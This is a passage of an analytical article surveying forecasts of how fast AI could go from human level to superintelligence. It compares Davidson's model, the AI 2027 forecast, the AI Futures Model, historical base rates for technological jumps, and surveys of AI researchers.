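| Under 10 years | 80% | 90% |

A lower requirement for AGI shortens takeoff in two ways. The gap can't be larger than the distance from existing systems to AGI, so a lower requirement rules out the largest gaps. Companies would also begin to cross the gap while their training runs still used a small share of the world's chips, so they could cross much of it by using a larger share. A forecaster who found both medians equally plausible would put the probability of a takeoff lasting under a year at 32.5%.

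Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected. With newer data, his model puts AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s instead of around 2040, according to *AI Futures Model* (2025), a post by the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*. Faster growth would also cross a given gap sooner, although companies that have already raised their spending have less room to raise it again.

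These figures cover only the period up to AGI. Davidson's best guess in the Open Philanthropy report is that going from AGI to superintelligence would take less than a year, unless people chose to go slower. He reasons that software efficiency already doubles about once a year, and that AGI would make software research more than ten times as productive. Ten doublings in a year would be a thousandfold gain, before allowing for diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland report that his model gives a 65% chance that software progress feeds on itself after full automation, typically with a 100- to 1,000-fold gain. But Davidson didn't design the model for this period, so the 65% deserves less trust than his figures for the period before AGI.

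### The AI 2027 takeoff forecast

The forecast that accompanied *AI 2027* in April 2025 covers the period that Davidson mostly left aside. Kokotajlo and Lifland divide the progress from a superhuman coder to superintelligence into three stages. For each stage, they estimate how long human researchers would take without AI help and with a fixed stock of chips, and then the uplift, which is the factor by which AI assistance would speed up software research.

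The first stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher. It does the whole job as well as the best human researcher, works 30 times as fast, and runs in 30 times as many copies as the company has human researchers. The second stage ends with a superintelligent AI researcher, which is better than the best human researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median researcher.

| Stage | Humans alone (median and 80% range) | Uplift, start to end | Simulated time (median) |
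|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 15% chance of no time at all; otherwise 4 years (1.5 to 10) | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent researcher | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

The last stage requires by far the most work but takes the least time. If uplift rises exponentially from 250 to 2,000 as the work proceeds, researchers complete 95 years of work in two months.

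The uplift of 5 at the start is much smaller than the hundredfold acceleration that Kokotajlo and Lifland expect in coding itself, since experiments still have to run on the same chips. They estimate the uplift by multiplying several smaller gains. For example, a company could concentrate its chips on its most promising project, because the code for the next experiment would be ready as soon as the last one finished. They guess that this alone would give a factor of 1.5 to 3. The product of all the factors is 5.8, which they round down to 5.

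For the uplift of 25, a similar list of factors gave 417, which Kokotajlo and Lifland thought was too high. They relied instead on two estimates, 26 and 24, that drew partly on surveys. They found the agreement surprising, but both estimates include the same factor of 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best one. That factor comes from a survey of eight current and former OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff. The rest of the lower estimate is based largely on five people at AI companies, whose answers to a similar question ranged from 1.5 to 20.

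The figure of 19 years comes from a calculation about diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that people need ten years' worth of research to build an AI as good as the company's median researcher, and five more to build one as good as its best. The step from median to best therefore raises cumulative research by half, from 10 years to 15. The next jump in ability is twice as large, so cumulative research has to rise by half twice, from 15 years to almost 34, which takes about 19 years. If the step from median to best took ten years instead of five, the same calculation would give 60 years, and with the same uplift the stage would last eleven months instead of under four.

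The median time for all three stages together is about 13 months, from March 2027 to April 2028, so the forecast puts the chance of a takeoff within a year at slightly less than even. This is longer than the nine-month sum of the three medians in the table because any stage can take decades longer than its median but only a few months less. The 80% range for superintelligence extends from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

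This range is still too narrow in one respect, because the simulation treats every uplift as known exactly. Each simulated time is inversely proportional to uplift, so halving all four values would double the median to about 26 months. The forecast also ignores growth in computing power, which would shorten the times. Professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch, whom Kokotajlo and Lifland consulted, expected the early stages to take longer. Their combined median was 0.55 years for the first stage and one year for the second.

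The scenario *AI 2027* has superintelligence arriving in December 2027, but that date isn't independent support for the forecast. In the AXRP podcast episode *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the timelines and takeoff forecasts came late in the project, when changing the speed of the story would have been a lot of work. The takeoff forecast influenced the spacing of the milestones, but it served mainly to explain the team's reasoning.

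### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the forecast with a single model of both the date and the speed. The model measures takeoff from the arrival of an "automated coder", which could replace a company's whole coding staff and is a somewhat lower bar than the superhuman coder. With Lifland's inputs, the model gives a 26% chance of superintelligence within a year of the automated coder and 43% within three years.

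A central factor in the new model is research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Once AI has automated all the research, better taste makes each experiment more valuable, but the remaining ideas get harder to find. If taste improves fast enough, each doubling of uplift takes less time than the last, even without more chips.

In the *AI 2027* forecast, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the median case of the new model, better taste alone would make each doubling take 1.2 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a month, ten doublings (a thousandfold gain) take a little over three months in the first case and 26 months in the second. The new model's takeoffs are slightly faster than this, because the model also includes growth in computing power and some continuing help from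 better coding.

The AI Futures Project is very uncertain about this ratio. Doublings get faster in 38% of the runs, and in 17% they speed up at least as steeply as in the old forecast. The median run has no such acceleration, so the probability of a fast takeoff comes largely from a minority of runs.

The probability also depends on the starting point. The model gives a 38% chance that takeoff from the superhuman coder is at least as fast as the old median of about a year, and a 26% chance that takeoff from the automated coder happens within a year. If the automated coder comes before AGI, Lifland's figure is also a lower bound on the probability of an equally fast step from AGI to superintelligence.

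The Project says its revision came more from improvements in modelling than from new evidence. For takeoff, most of the difference came from a lower estimate of how quickly AI gets better at research taste. The Project now bases this estimate on how fast past systems moved through the range of human ability on various measures. That evidence is better than a guess, but it comes from other skills, and progress in chess or image recognition could be a poor guide to how fast AI learns to choose good experiments.

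Lifland adjusted the model's output to reach his own estimates, raising the chance of a takeoff within a year from 26% to 30%, and within three years from 43% to 60%. The three-year adjustment is larger because the model omits the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy, which would take time to have an effect. He also expects companies with abundant AI labour to move into research that needs less computing power. Kokotajlo made a similar adjustment towards faster takeoffs, but he trusts the model less on the speed of takeoff than on the date of the automated coder.

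In this model, earlier takeoffs tend to be faster. Among runs that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have faster acceleration than the *AI 2027* forecast assumed, about twice the share in all runs. This is partly because the Project chose to correlate progress in coding with progress in taste. Kokotajlo isn't sure the link is right, and suspects that a late takeoff could be extremely fast because so many chips would have accumulated by then.

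One criticism is that the model has too many parameters. In its research note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), METR, an organization that tests AI systems on long tasks, counts 33, compared with 8 in its own model. METR acknowledges that a detailed model can be more accurate, but warns that it is also more likely to overfit and harder to understand. The most telling example is the input that determines whether each doubling of the length of task AI can complete gets easier. Changing it could move the automated coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049. This example concerns the date rather than the takeoff, but in a model that links the two, an error in one can easily affect the other.

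### The 2026 revisions

The model's developers accepted part of this criticism. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Brendan Halstead write that people strongly disagree about how the task-length trend will bend, and that nobody knows what task length corresponds to an automated coder. They added two other ways to estimate when an automated coder will arrive, from AI companies' revenue and from coding uplift, to which they give the most weight. These changes affect when takeoff begins more than how long it lasts.

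Another change affects the length of takeoff. Earlier versions let improvements in algorithms take effect without training a new model. The 2026 version simulates the leading company's training runs, so a better algorithm takes effect only in the next run. Including this delay, which Ord calls the generation time, made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. The developers cite the earlier omission as a reason to expect that they have missed other things too.

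A forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research pointed the other way, suggesting that AI's research taste was improving faster than Lifland had thought. He raised his median for one measure of that improvement from 2.1 to 2.3, and his estimate of the ratio of the best researchers' taste to the median researcher's from 3.7 to 4.

Halstead used his own judgement to adjust the results after the simulation had finished. To allow for the automation of chip production, he drew a maximum length for each takeoff from four options (two years, five years, ten years or no limit). To allow for unknown delays, he gave each run a 25% chance of having a minimum length of six months, which removes a quarter of the takeoffs that would have been shorter than that. Neither rule can move a run across the one-year line, so they don't change the probability of a takeoff within a year. Only his separate decision to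 reweight the runs by date could change it. He counts a takeoff as complete when AI matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is short of superintelligence.

The developers also clarified that their forecasts now assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. Their earlier documentation implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, but some of the developers had left them out. An unconditional probability must also account for the chance that people slow AI down. For example, if a forecaster gives a 30% chance of a takeoff within a year at full speed, and a one-in-three chance that a slowdown would prevent it, the unconditional probability is 20%.

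### Estimates of the returns to software research

Much of the disagreement between modellers is about r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, parallel researchers never duplicate each other's work, r stays constant, and the first doubling of efficiency takes a month. The time needed for a thousandfold gain then depends on r as follows.

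| r | Who holds this view | Thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025 | 2.5 months |
| 2 | Davidson's best guess in 2022 | 3.3 months |
| 1.2 | Davidson's later estimate | 6.3 months |
| 1 | The borderline for acceleration | 10 months |
| 0.8 | An example of a value below the borderline | 25 months |

If the first doubling takes three months instead, every time in the table triples. The gain still takes under eight months with an r of 4, but it takes 19 months with an r of 1.2.

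Davidson estimates r mainly from efficiency, measured by how much less computation a newer algorithm needs to match an older system. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that this misses abilities the older methods could not have reached with any amount of computation. In their example, Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years and still lose to the best chess programs. Davidson doubles his estimate to allow for new abilities, but Kokotajlo and Lifland consider this insufficient.

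Measuring efficiency alone probably understates r, but that doesn't show that r is 4. That figure depends on the guess that people need five more years to get from an AI as good as the median researcher to one as good as the best. Ten years would give 2.3, close to Davidson's earlier estimate. At the ends of the 80% range given with that guess, one year would give an r of about 17 and 25 years would give about 1.3.

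Davidson published his later work through Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. In April 2025, before it was published, Kokotajlo and Lifland reported that he gave a 50% chance that fully automating AI research would compress three years of normal AI progress into one. He calculated that three years of progress means 1,000 to 10,000 times as much effective compute. In his 2023 model, going from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AGI takes about the same increase. Nobody has good evidence about how much more superintelligence would take, but if it is a similar increase again, his 50% is close to a probability of a hard takeoff within a year.

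The gain also depends on how much room software has to improve. Davidson interviewed people about how far AI could exceed the efficiency of the human brain, in order to estimate this room for *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a Forethought paper he wrote with Tom Houlden. In a reply to critics, he conceded that the true uncertainty is far larger than the range in his Monte Carlo simulation, and agreed that a much wider range would give more probability to really dramatic explosions.

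Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade, a broader claim that is easily confused with these estimates. It multiplies the growth in AI companies' chips for running their systems (2.5-fold a year) by the growth in how efficiently they run them (tenfold a year). If both trends lasted until AI contributed as much research as humans, AI research effort would then grow about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by around 4%. The argument doesn't require an explosion in software, and a tenfold acceleration of technology in general is compatible with a soft takeoff.

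### Would a fixed supply of chips stop the loop?

Researchers test new algorithms by running experiments, which need chips. If the number of chips stays fixed while AI labour multiplies, each AI researcher gets less computing power per hour of work.

Kokotajlo and Lifland used informal polls to estimate how much the speed of research depends on computing power. In a Twitter poll with 185 responses, the median answer was that ten times as much computing power would speed up a researcher's work by a factor between 1.2 and 2. Six AI safety researchers said that a tenth as much would slow them to 60% of their current speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that researchers at leading companies depend more on computing power, and guessed that the same cut would slow them to 40%.

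They then considered researchers who work 30 times as fast and so have a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thought. They estimated that each hour would be 22% as productive, which makes progress about seven times as fast instead of 30. If the relationship follows a simple power law, the six researchers' answer of 60% would have given a factor of about 14, and an answer of 20% would have given less than 3. This part of the forecast therefore varies about fivefold depending on an answer that researchers can only guess.

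Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, researchers connected with Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, think the bottleneck is severe. They argue that r is probably near or below 1 once you account for research's dependence on experiments and data. Even if r starts above 1, they expect it to fall below 1 soon, so the loop would improve efficiency less than tenfold. Epoch's simulation, GATE, makes research depend on investment and doesn't let better software feed directly into more research. By default, it also limits software to 10,000 times its present efficiency, compared with a trillion times in Davidson's model. These assumptions lead to slower takeoffs.

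Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that AI can make better use of the same chips by choosing better experiments. If running experiments takes up half the research process and AI can't speed it up, progress seems limited to twice its present speed. But an AI that chose experiments four times as valuable would make four times the progress from the same number of experiments. They cite their survey of company researchers, who thought a company with only the best staff would progress about six times as fast as one with only median staff. Differences in choosing experiments accounted for a factor of about three.

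The reply refutes a strict limit based on how researchers spend their time now, but it doesn't establish how much better than humans AI could be at choosing experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that there is room for at least a thousandfold improvement on the best humans in this skill alone. In Luuk's model of experiment selection, an advantage that large is possible only if the best humans find the best available experiment at most once in a thousand tries. His model counts each hypothesis as either productive or useless, so it may understate the value of a brilliant choice. Still, a survey about differences between human colleagues is weak evidence for a thousandfold gain.

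The other physical limit is the time needed to train a new system. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) examines both training times of several months and the cost of experiments, and concludes that possible workarounds could still allow a runaway loop. Because this conclusion is about what could happen, it argues against a probability near zero but gives little support to a high one.

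### Which inputs are measured and which are guessed

Only some of the values in the AI Futures Model are based on data, and the AI Futures Project describes the rest as intuitive guesses. The other models also combine data with intuitive guesses.

| Input | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|
| Growth of training compute, spending and chip performance | Measurement, with estimates where companies keep figures private |
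| Efficiency of algorithms | Measurement on particular tasks; two analyses of the same image-recognition test found doubling times of 10 and 16 months |
| Length of tasks AI can complete | Measurement by METR |
| Effect of computing power on research speed | Informal polls, then a downward adjustment |
| Difference between the best and the median researcher | A survey of eight people |
| Compute needed for AGI, and the gap from 20% to 100% of tasks | Judgement, with weak evidence from biology and existing AI |
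| Years that humans alone would need for each stage | Judgement |
| Limits of software efficiency | Speculative estimates from interviews |

The measured inputs mostly describe AI before it automates research, so they are much more useful for estimating when a takeoff could begin than how long it would last. Its length depends on how systems that don't yet exist will improve. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he expected little evidence about takeoff speed in the following year. He thought disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more at this stage than evidence about the value of any particular input.

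## Historical base rates for sudden technological jumps

Some forecasters start from history instead of equations or simulations. They pick a class of past cases that resemble the arrival of advanced AI, count how many involved a sudden jump, and use that share as a starting probability, or base rate. If 3 out of 30 similar technologies jumped, the starting probability is 10%. They then use the odds rule to adjust it for anything that makes AI different. Forecasters using this method must judge which past cases are similar, but they don't need a view on growth exponents or research taste.

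### Jumps in technological trends

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, counts jumps in technology generally, covering 38 trends from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs. Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the *AI 2027* takeoff forecast, was one of its four main authors.

The researchers extended each trend at its past rate, usually as a straight line or an exponential curve, and measured how many years early each new record came. In their example, a measure that rises by two units a year stood at 600 five years ago, and a new invention takes it to 800. That is a hundred years of progress in five years, so the jump is 95 years. They called a jump "large" if it was at least 100 years, and "robust" if one of them judged that it clearly broke with an established trend. A jump in a sparse or erratic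 record didn't count as robust.

Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more, 15 had a large one, and 12 (32%) had one that was both large and robust. Ten events produced all the large, robust jumps.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
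| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 (for military payloads) |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
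| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | About 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) writes that much of the data seems unreliable, but she would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three events. An earlier AI Impacts page, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, called the base rate "extremely low" when the group had verified only about five cases. The 2020 count led Grace to think large jumps are more common than she had believed, though still not very common.

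Many of the jumps were in measures that few people were trying to maximize. The 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, while the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. The steamship *Great Eastern* apparently never filled its cargo holds. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same energy. A jump on one AI test is therefore more likely than a jump in the overall value of what AI can do, but a hard takeoff needs something closer to the second.

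Transatlantic flight shows how steady progress can produce a sudden result. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but they couldn't break the record for crossing the Atlantic until they had the range, and by then they were about four times as fast as the best liners. AI could follow the same pattern if it can replace a researcher only after reaching a minimum standard in every skill the job requires, because by then it would be far better than humans at some of those skills. AI Impacts considers this argument weak because people can usually work alongside a new technology before it replaces them, which means much of the gain arrives earlier.

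Grace also noticed that jumps tend to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Progress accelerated sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. These lasting changes may be more relevant to a hard takeoff than the jumps themselves, since a takeoff requires progress to stay fast.

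### Why the count is too high

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes a deliberate search for jumps. The group gathered about ninety suggestions through Facebook, the question site Quora and a bounty for good examples, then studied those that looked promising and had usable data.

If 50 of 1,000 trends (5%) contain a large, robust jump, and a search finds 12 of those 50 and 26 of the other 950, the sample of 38 trends has a jump rate of 32%, over six times the true rate. For this to happen, a trend with a jump need only be about nine times as likely to enter the sample as a trend without one, which seems plausible when people are offering money for jumps. AI Impacts therefore treats its 32% as a loose upper bound for similar trends. The group also studied some trends over short periods and may have missed jumps outside them, which would make its rate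 too low, but this error is smaller.

*A prior for technological discontinuities* takes 50 technologies from a general Wikipedia list, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps, to try to avoid favoring technologies that jumped. Based on an independent investigator's brief reading about each one, it counts 19 that jumped, 13 that might have and 18 that probably hadn't. Twelve of the jumps (24% of the technologies) were big. If a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, the rate falls to 4 in 50, or 8%.

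That assumption has a little support. Someone from AI Impacts commented that the group had already studied eight of the 50 technologies and found large, robust jumps in three. The investigator had rated seven of those eight as plausibly big jumps. But eight is a very small sample, and the entries on the list vary in breadth, from condoms to all of robotics. A broad field is more likely to contain a jump somewhere, even if most of its parts improve smoothly.

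In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) used data on 53 technologies and found that costs tend to fall exponentially, at a different rate for each technology. They model cost as a random walk with drift, so it falls by a typical percentage each year, plus or minus a random amount. A forecaster who used these technologies as a reference class would expect AI to stay fairly close to its trend.

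### A hundred years of progress in a fast-moving field

Any of these base rates is hard to apply to AI because jumps are measured in years of progress. When a trend grows by 1% a year, a hundred-year jump multiplies it by only 2.7. At Davidson's rate of 3.2-fold a year for effective compute, a hundred-year jump would multiply it by more than 10^50. His gap between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AGI is eight years of progress at that rate, so even crossing it overnight would fall short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

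A commenter on the 50-technology count similarly calculated that a secret government project spending $1 trillion would be slightly under four years ahead of the trend in computing power. The largest AI projects at the time cost about $100 million, one ten-thousandth as much.

The base rate for large jumps applies to a hard takeoff only if superintelligence is far from human-level AI, and estimates of that distance disagree. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median guesses for how long humans alone would need to get from a superhuman coder to superintelligence add up to 118 years, so an overnight takeoff would count as a large jump by their figures.

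A hard takeoff might not contain any single jump. AI Impacts accepts that a feedback loop in which each step comes slightly faster than the last isn't strictly a discontinuity, though it could look much like one to the people living through it. But it objects that feedback loops are common and very rarely go fast enough and far enough to dominate everything else.

### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson uses a reference class with fewer and much larger cases, the times when the growth rate of the whole economy changed. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum, he divides human history into three eras, each with a roughly steady growth rate.

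| Era | Time for the economy to double | Speed-up on the previous era | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | About 250,000 years | | 9 |
| Farming | About 900 years | About 250-fold | 7 |
| Industry | About 15 years | About 60-fold | 10 (by 2008) |

Hanson writes that a third transition on the same pattern would reduce the economy's doubling time to between a week and a month, but dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months. His shorter figures fit better with the statistical model he prefers in the paper behind the idea, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998). In that model, the Industrial Revolution is still under way, and the economy is heading for a doubling time of 6.3 years. Another speed-up like the earlier ones would then reduce the doubling time to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks.

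The paper's other model fits the same data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%. It splits the Industrial Revolution into two smaller accelerations, of about 15-fold and 4-fold. If the next transition resembles the first of these, the economy would double in one year; if it resembles the second, in four years. If it resembles the earlier transitions, the economy would still double in weeks. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson says only that the history "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days.

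The data are also thin. There are no records of output for most of the period, so Hanson relies on estimates that the economic historian Brad De Long inferred from population, and on genetic evidence for the size of the earliest populations. *A note on historical economic growth* points out that the record could reflect one continuous acceleration instead of separate modes, in which case there are no transitions to count. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* notes that the growth rate has been roughly constant since 1900 but has risen greatly over the long run, so the same history can support a forecast of either steady growth or acceleration.

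Hanson's next era might not be a hard takeoff. He expects very fast growth once machines can do most mental work about as well as people, even if they become no more intelligent, because factories can make machine workers much faster than people can raise and educate children. His analogy also allows a gradual start. Both earlier transitions took less than one doubling time of the era before, so by the same pattern the next one could take up to about 15 years.

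Hanson, who argued for gradual progress in a debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, also thinks this history counts against one AI project gaining a decisive lead over everyone else. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016*, he says the first farmers and the first industrial countries gained a significant advantage but not a decisive one. Other groups copied their innovations or traded with them. He finds a massive rise in growth rates plausible in principle, but thinks it very unlikely that a single superintelligent AI would cause one. The notes define a "hard takeoff" as a single AI gaining a decisive advantage within weeks or days, so his scepticism is about a narrower event than a jump to superintelligence within months.

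The historical pattern might not hold if progress became much faster. If AI capability doubled every month, a rival six months behind would have 1/64 of the leader's capability. Rivals would have to copy advances within weeks to keep the gap small, whereas other countries had decades to copy industry. Rivals who started almost level, or who could steal or buy the leader's software, could still keep up.

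### Human evolution as a precedent

According to *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, people who expect a sudden jump in AI usually cite human evolution. Our ancestors were once no more capable than chimpanzees, but in a geologically short time humans developed language, art and science and came to dominate the world. A passage quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* treats the gap between humans and chimpanzees, who share 95% of our DNA, as weak evidence that general intelligence has a critical threshold. If so, AI could improve steadily for years until one more modest change made it far more powerful.

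Paul Christiano, who favours gradual progress, accepts the facts but draws a different lesson. In an argument that *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes at length, he says that evolution was not mainly selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or the accumulation of culture, so simple changes that could make them much better at these things were still available. AI developers, by contrast, are trying to build useful abilities all along. AI Impacts adds that if evolution had selected for human-like success, it could probably have produced animals with chimpanzee-sized brains that were like humans but somewhat less capable.

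The jump might also have had little to do with individual intelligence. The Open Philanthropy notes cite Joseph Henrich's argument in *The Secret of Our Success* that humans pulled ahead after they became good enough at passing on knowledge through culture. Hanson thinks a large community of AIs could advance quickly in a similar way, but he points out that computers have long been able to share knowledge easily.

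Christiano's reading seems stronger for skills that developers can measure and sell, such as writing code, and weaker for skills that are hard to test, such as choosing a good research direction, where a simple improvement could go unnoticed for longer. Neither reading gives a base rate, since human evolution is a single case and took far longer than months. It is better evidence about how far AI has to go than about how long that will take, and Davidson used it that way in his estimate of the last stretch to AGI.

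### How the choice of class changes the starting probability

The counts above support starting probabilities from almost zero to about a third. The last column of the table shows each probability after a forecaster updates on evidence that is three times as likely if a jump is coming as if it isn't.

| Class | Count | Starting probability | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trends that people suspected of jumping | 12 of 38 | 32% | 58% |
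| Technologies on a general list, any big jump | 12 of 50 | 24% | 49% |
| The same list, large and robust jumps only | About 4 of 50 | 8% | 21% |
| Ten years of a typical AI Impacts trend | 0.1% a year | 1% | 3% |
| Economic transitions per doubling, over the next five doublings | 2 in 26 | 33% | 60% |
| Economic transitions per year, over the next 75 years | 2 in 2 million years | Under 0.01% | About 0.02% |

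The last two rows use the same two events, the arrival of farming and of industry, and cover the same length of time, since five doublings at 15 years each take 75 years. They differ only in whether the forecaster counts opportunities in doublings or in years. Counting in doublings makes more sense if a new growth mode becomes possible once the economy reaches a certain size, which Hanson suggests as one explanation, but two events can hardly confirm that explanation.

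Grace also reports that about 14% of all the progress in the AI Impacts trends came from large, robust jumps, a figure that may be closer to what a forecaster needs. If the step from AGI to superintelligence were like a randomly chosen stretch of progress in those trends, it would have about a 14% chance of coming in such a jump. The selection of the trends probably inflates this number too. The two AI trends in the study, chess and image recognition, had no jumps of even ten years, but AI's record is too short to settle the question.

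Adjusting for what is special about AI can matter as much as choosing the reference class. *A prior for technological discontinuities* raised its estimate from roughly 10% for technologies in general to 30% for AI, and acknowledged that the adjustment was not principled. It gave as one possible reason that the language model GPT-3 might have been a jump, but commenters replied that GPT-3 had followed a known trend in how performance improves with size. The paper also allowed that the historical rates might apply only while humans do the research, and in most accounts of a hard takeoff AI does nearly all of it.

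## Surveys of AI researchers since 2012

Another way to estimate the probability of a fast takeoff is to ask people who work on AI. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom did so in 2012 and 2013, and AI Impacts has put similar questions to AI researchers since 2016. The median estimate for a takeoff within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 10% in 2012–13, 2016, 2022 and 2023.

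### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They told respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, then asked how likely it was that, within two years and within thirty years of that point, there would be machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". Respondents picked each probability from a menu in steps of 1%.

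| Group | Replies | Within 2 years (median) | Within 30 years (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 10% | 60% |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 15% | 90% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 (10%) | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 5% | 50% |
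| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 10% | 75% |

The overall figures depend a lot on who replied. People at the AGI conferences, who were committed to building general intelligence, gave the highest probabilities. They made up a fifth of those invited but 42% of those who answered, perhaps because they knew Müller and Bostrom, who had hosted or organized the conferences. The most-cited authors gave 5%, but only 29 of them replied.

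The mean answer for two years was 19%, almost twice the median of 10%, because most people gave low numbers and a minority gave much higher ones. The standard deviation was 24 percentage points. How high the highest answers were affects the mean but not the median. Both are legitimate summaries, so someone who quotes 10% as "what experts think" has chosen the lower of two figures.

### The AI Impacts surveys

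*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a May and June 2016 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, in 2015. Its definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is more demanding than Müller and Bostrom's, because it requires that unaided machines "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

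Respondents gave a median probability of 10% that AI would be vastly better than humans at all tasks two years after HLMI, with the middle half of answers between 1% and 25%. The median probability of explosive improvement in technology worldwide over the same two years was 20%, with the middle half between 5% and 50%.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 with authors from the same two conferences, and in October 2023 with authors from six venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares the results of all three surveys.

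| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 (21% of those contacted) | 738 | 2,778 (15% of those contacted) |
| Even chance of HLMI by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| AI vastly better than humans within 2 years of HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The same within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Explosive technological progress within 2 years of HLMI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The same within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |

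The 10% is less well supported than the large number of respondents in 2023 may suggest. AI Impacts gives each person only some of the questions to keep the survey short, so only 281 people, about a tenth of the participants, answered the one about vastly better AI. In 2022, 371 people answered it.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 drew much more attention to AI. The forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years closer, while the two-year probability didn't change. These results can be consistent, since a researcher impressed by GPT-4 could expect HLMI sooner without concluding anything about what happens after it. But anyone who accepts the models in which earlier AGI goes with a faster takeoff should also have raised the two-year probability.

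AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at the same six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies (10%) and analysed 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. The year by which respondents gave HLMI an even chance of arriving moved another five years earlier, to 2042. The article reports no answers about takeoff speed.

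### Accepting the argument but doubting the speed

AI Impacts also asked some respondents how likely a version of the intelligence explosion argument was to be broadly correct. The argument is that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. In all three surveys the median answer was "about even", the category from 41% to 60%.

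If researchers think the argument is about as likely true as not, it seems hard to explain why they give only a 10% probability to its most dramatic consequence, vastly better AI within two years.

In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the median answer on whether the argument for an intelligence explosion is correct was "about even", but respondents disagreed widely. Only 24% of the 299 respondents chose that middle category, though no other category was more popular. AI Impacts gave each participant only one of the three questions about an intelligence explosion, so the medians for those questions come from different groups of people.

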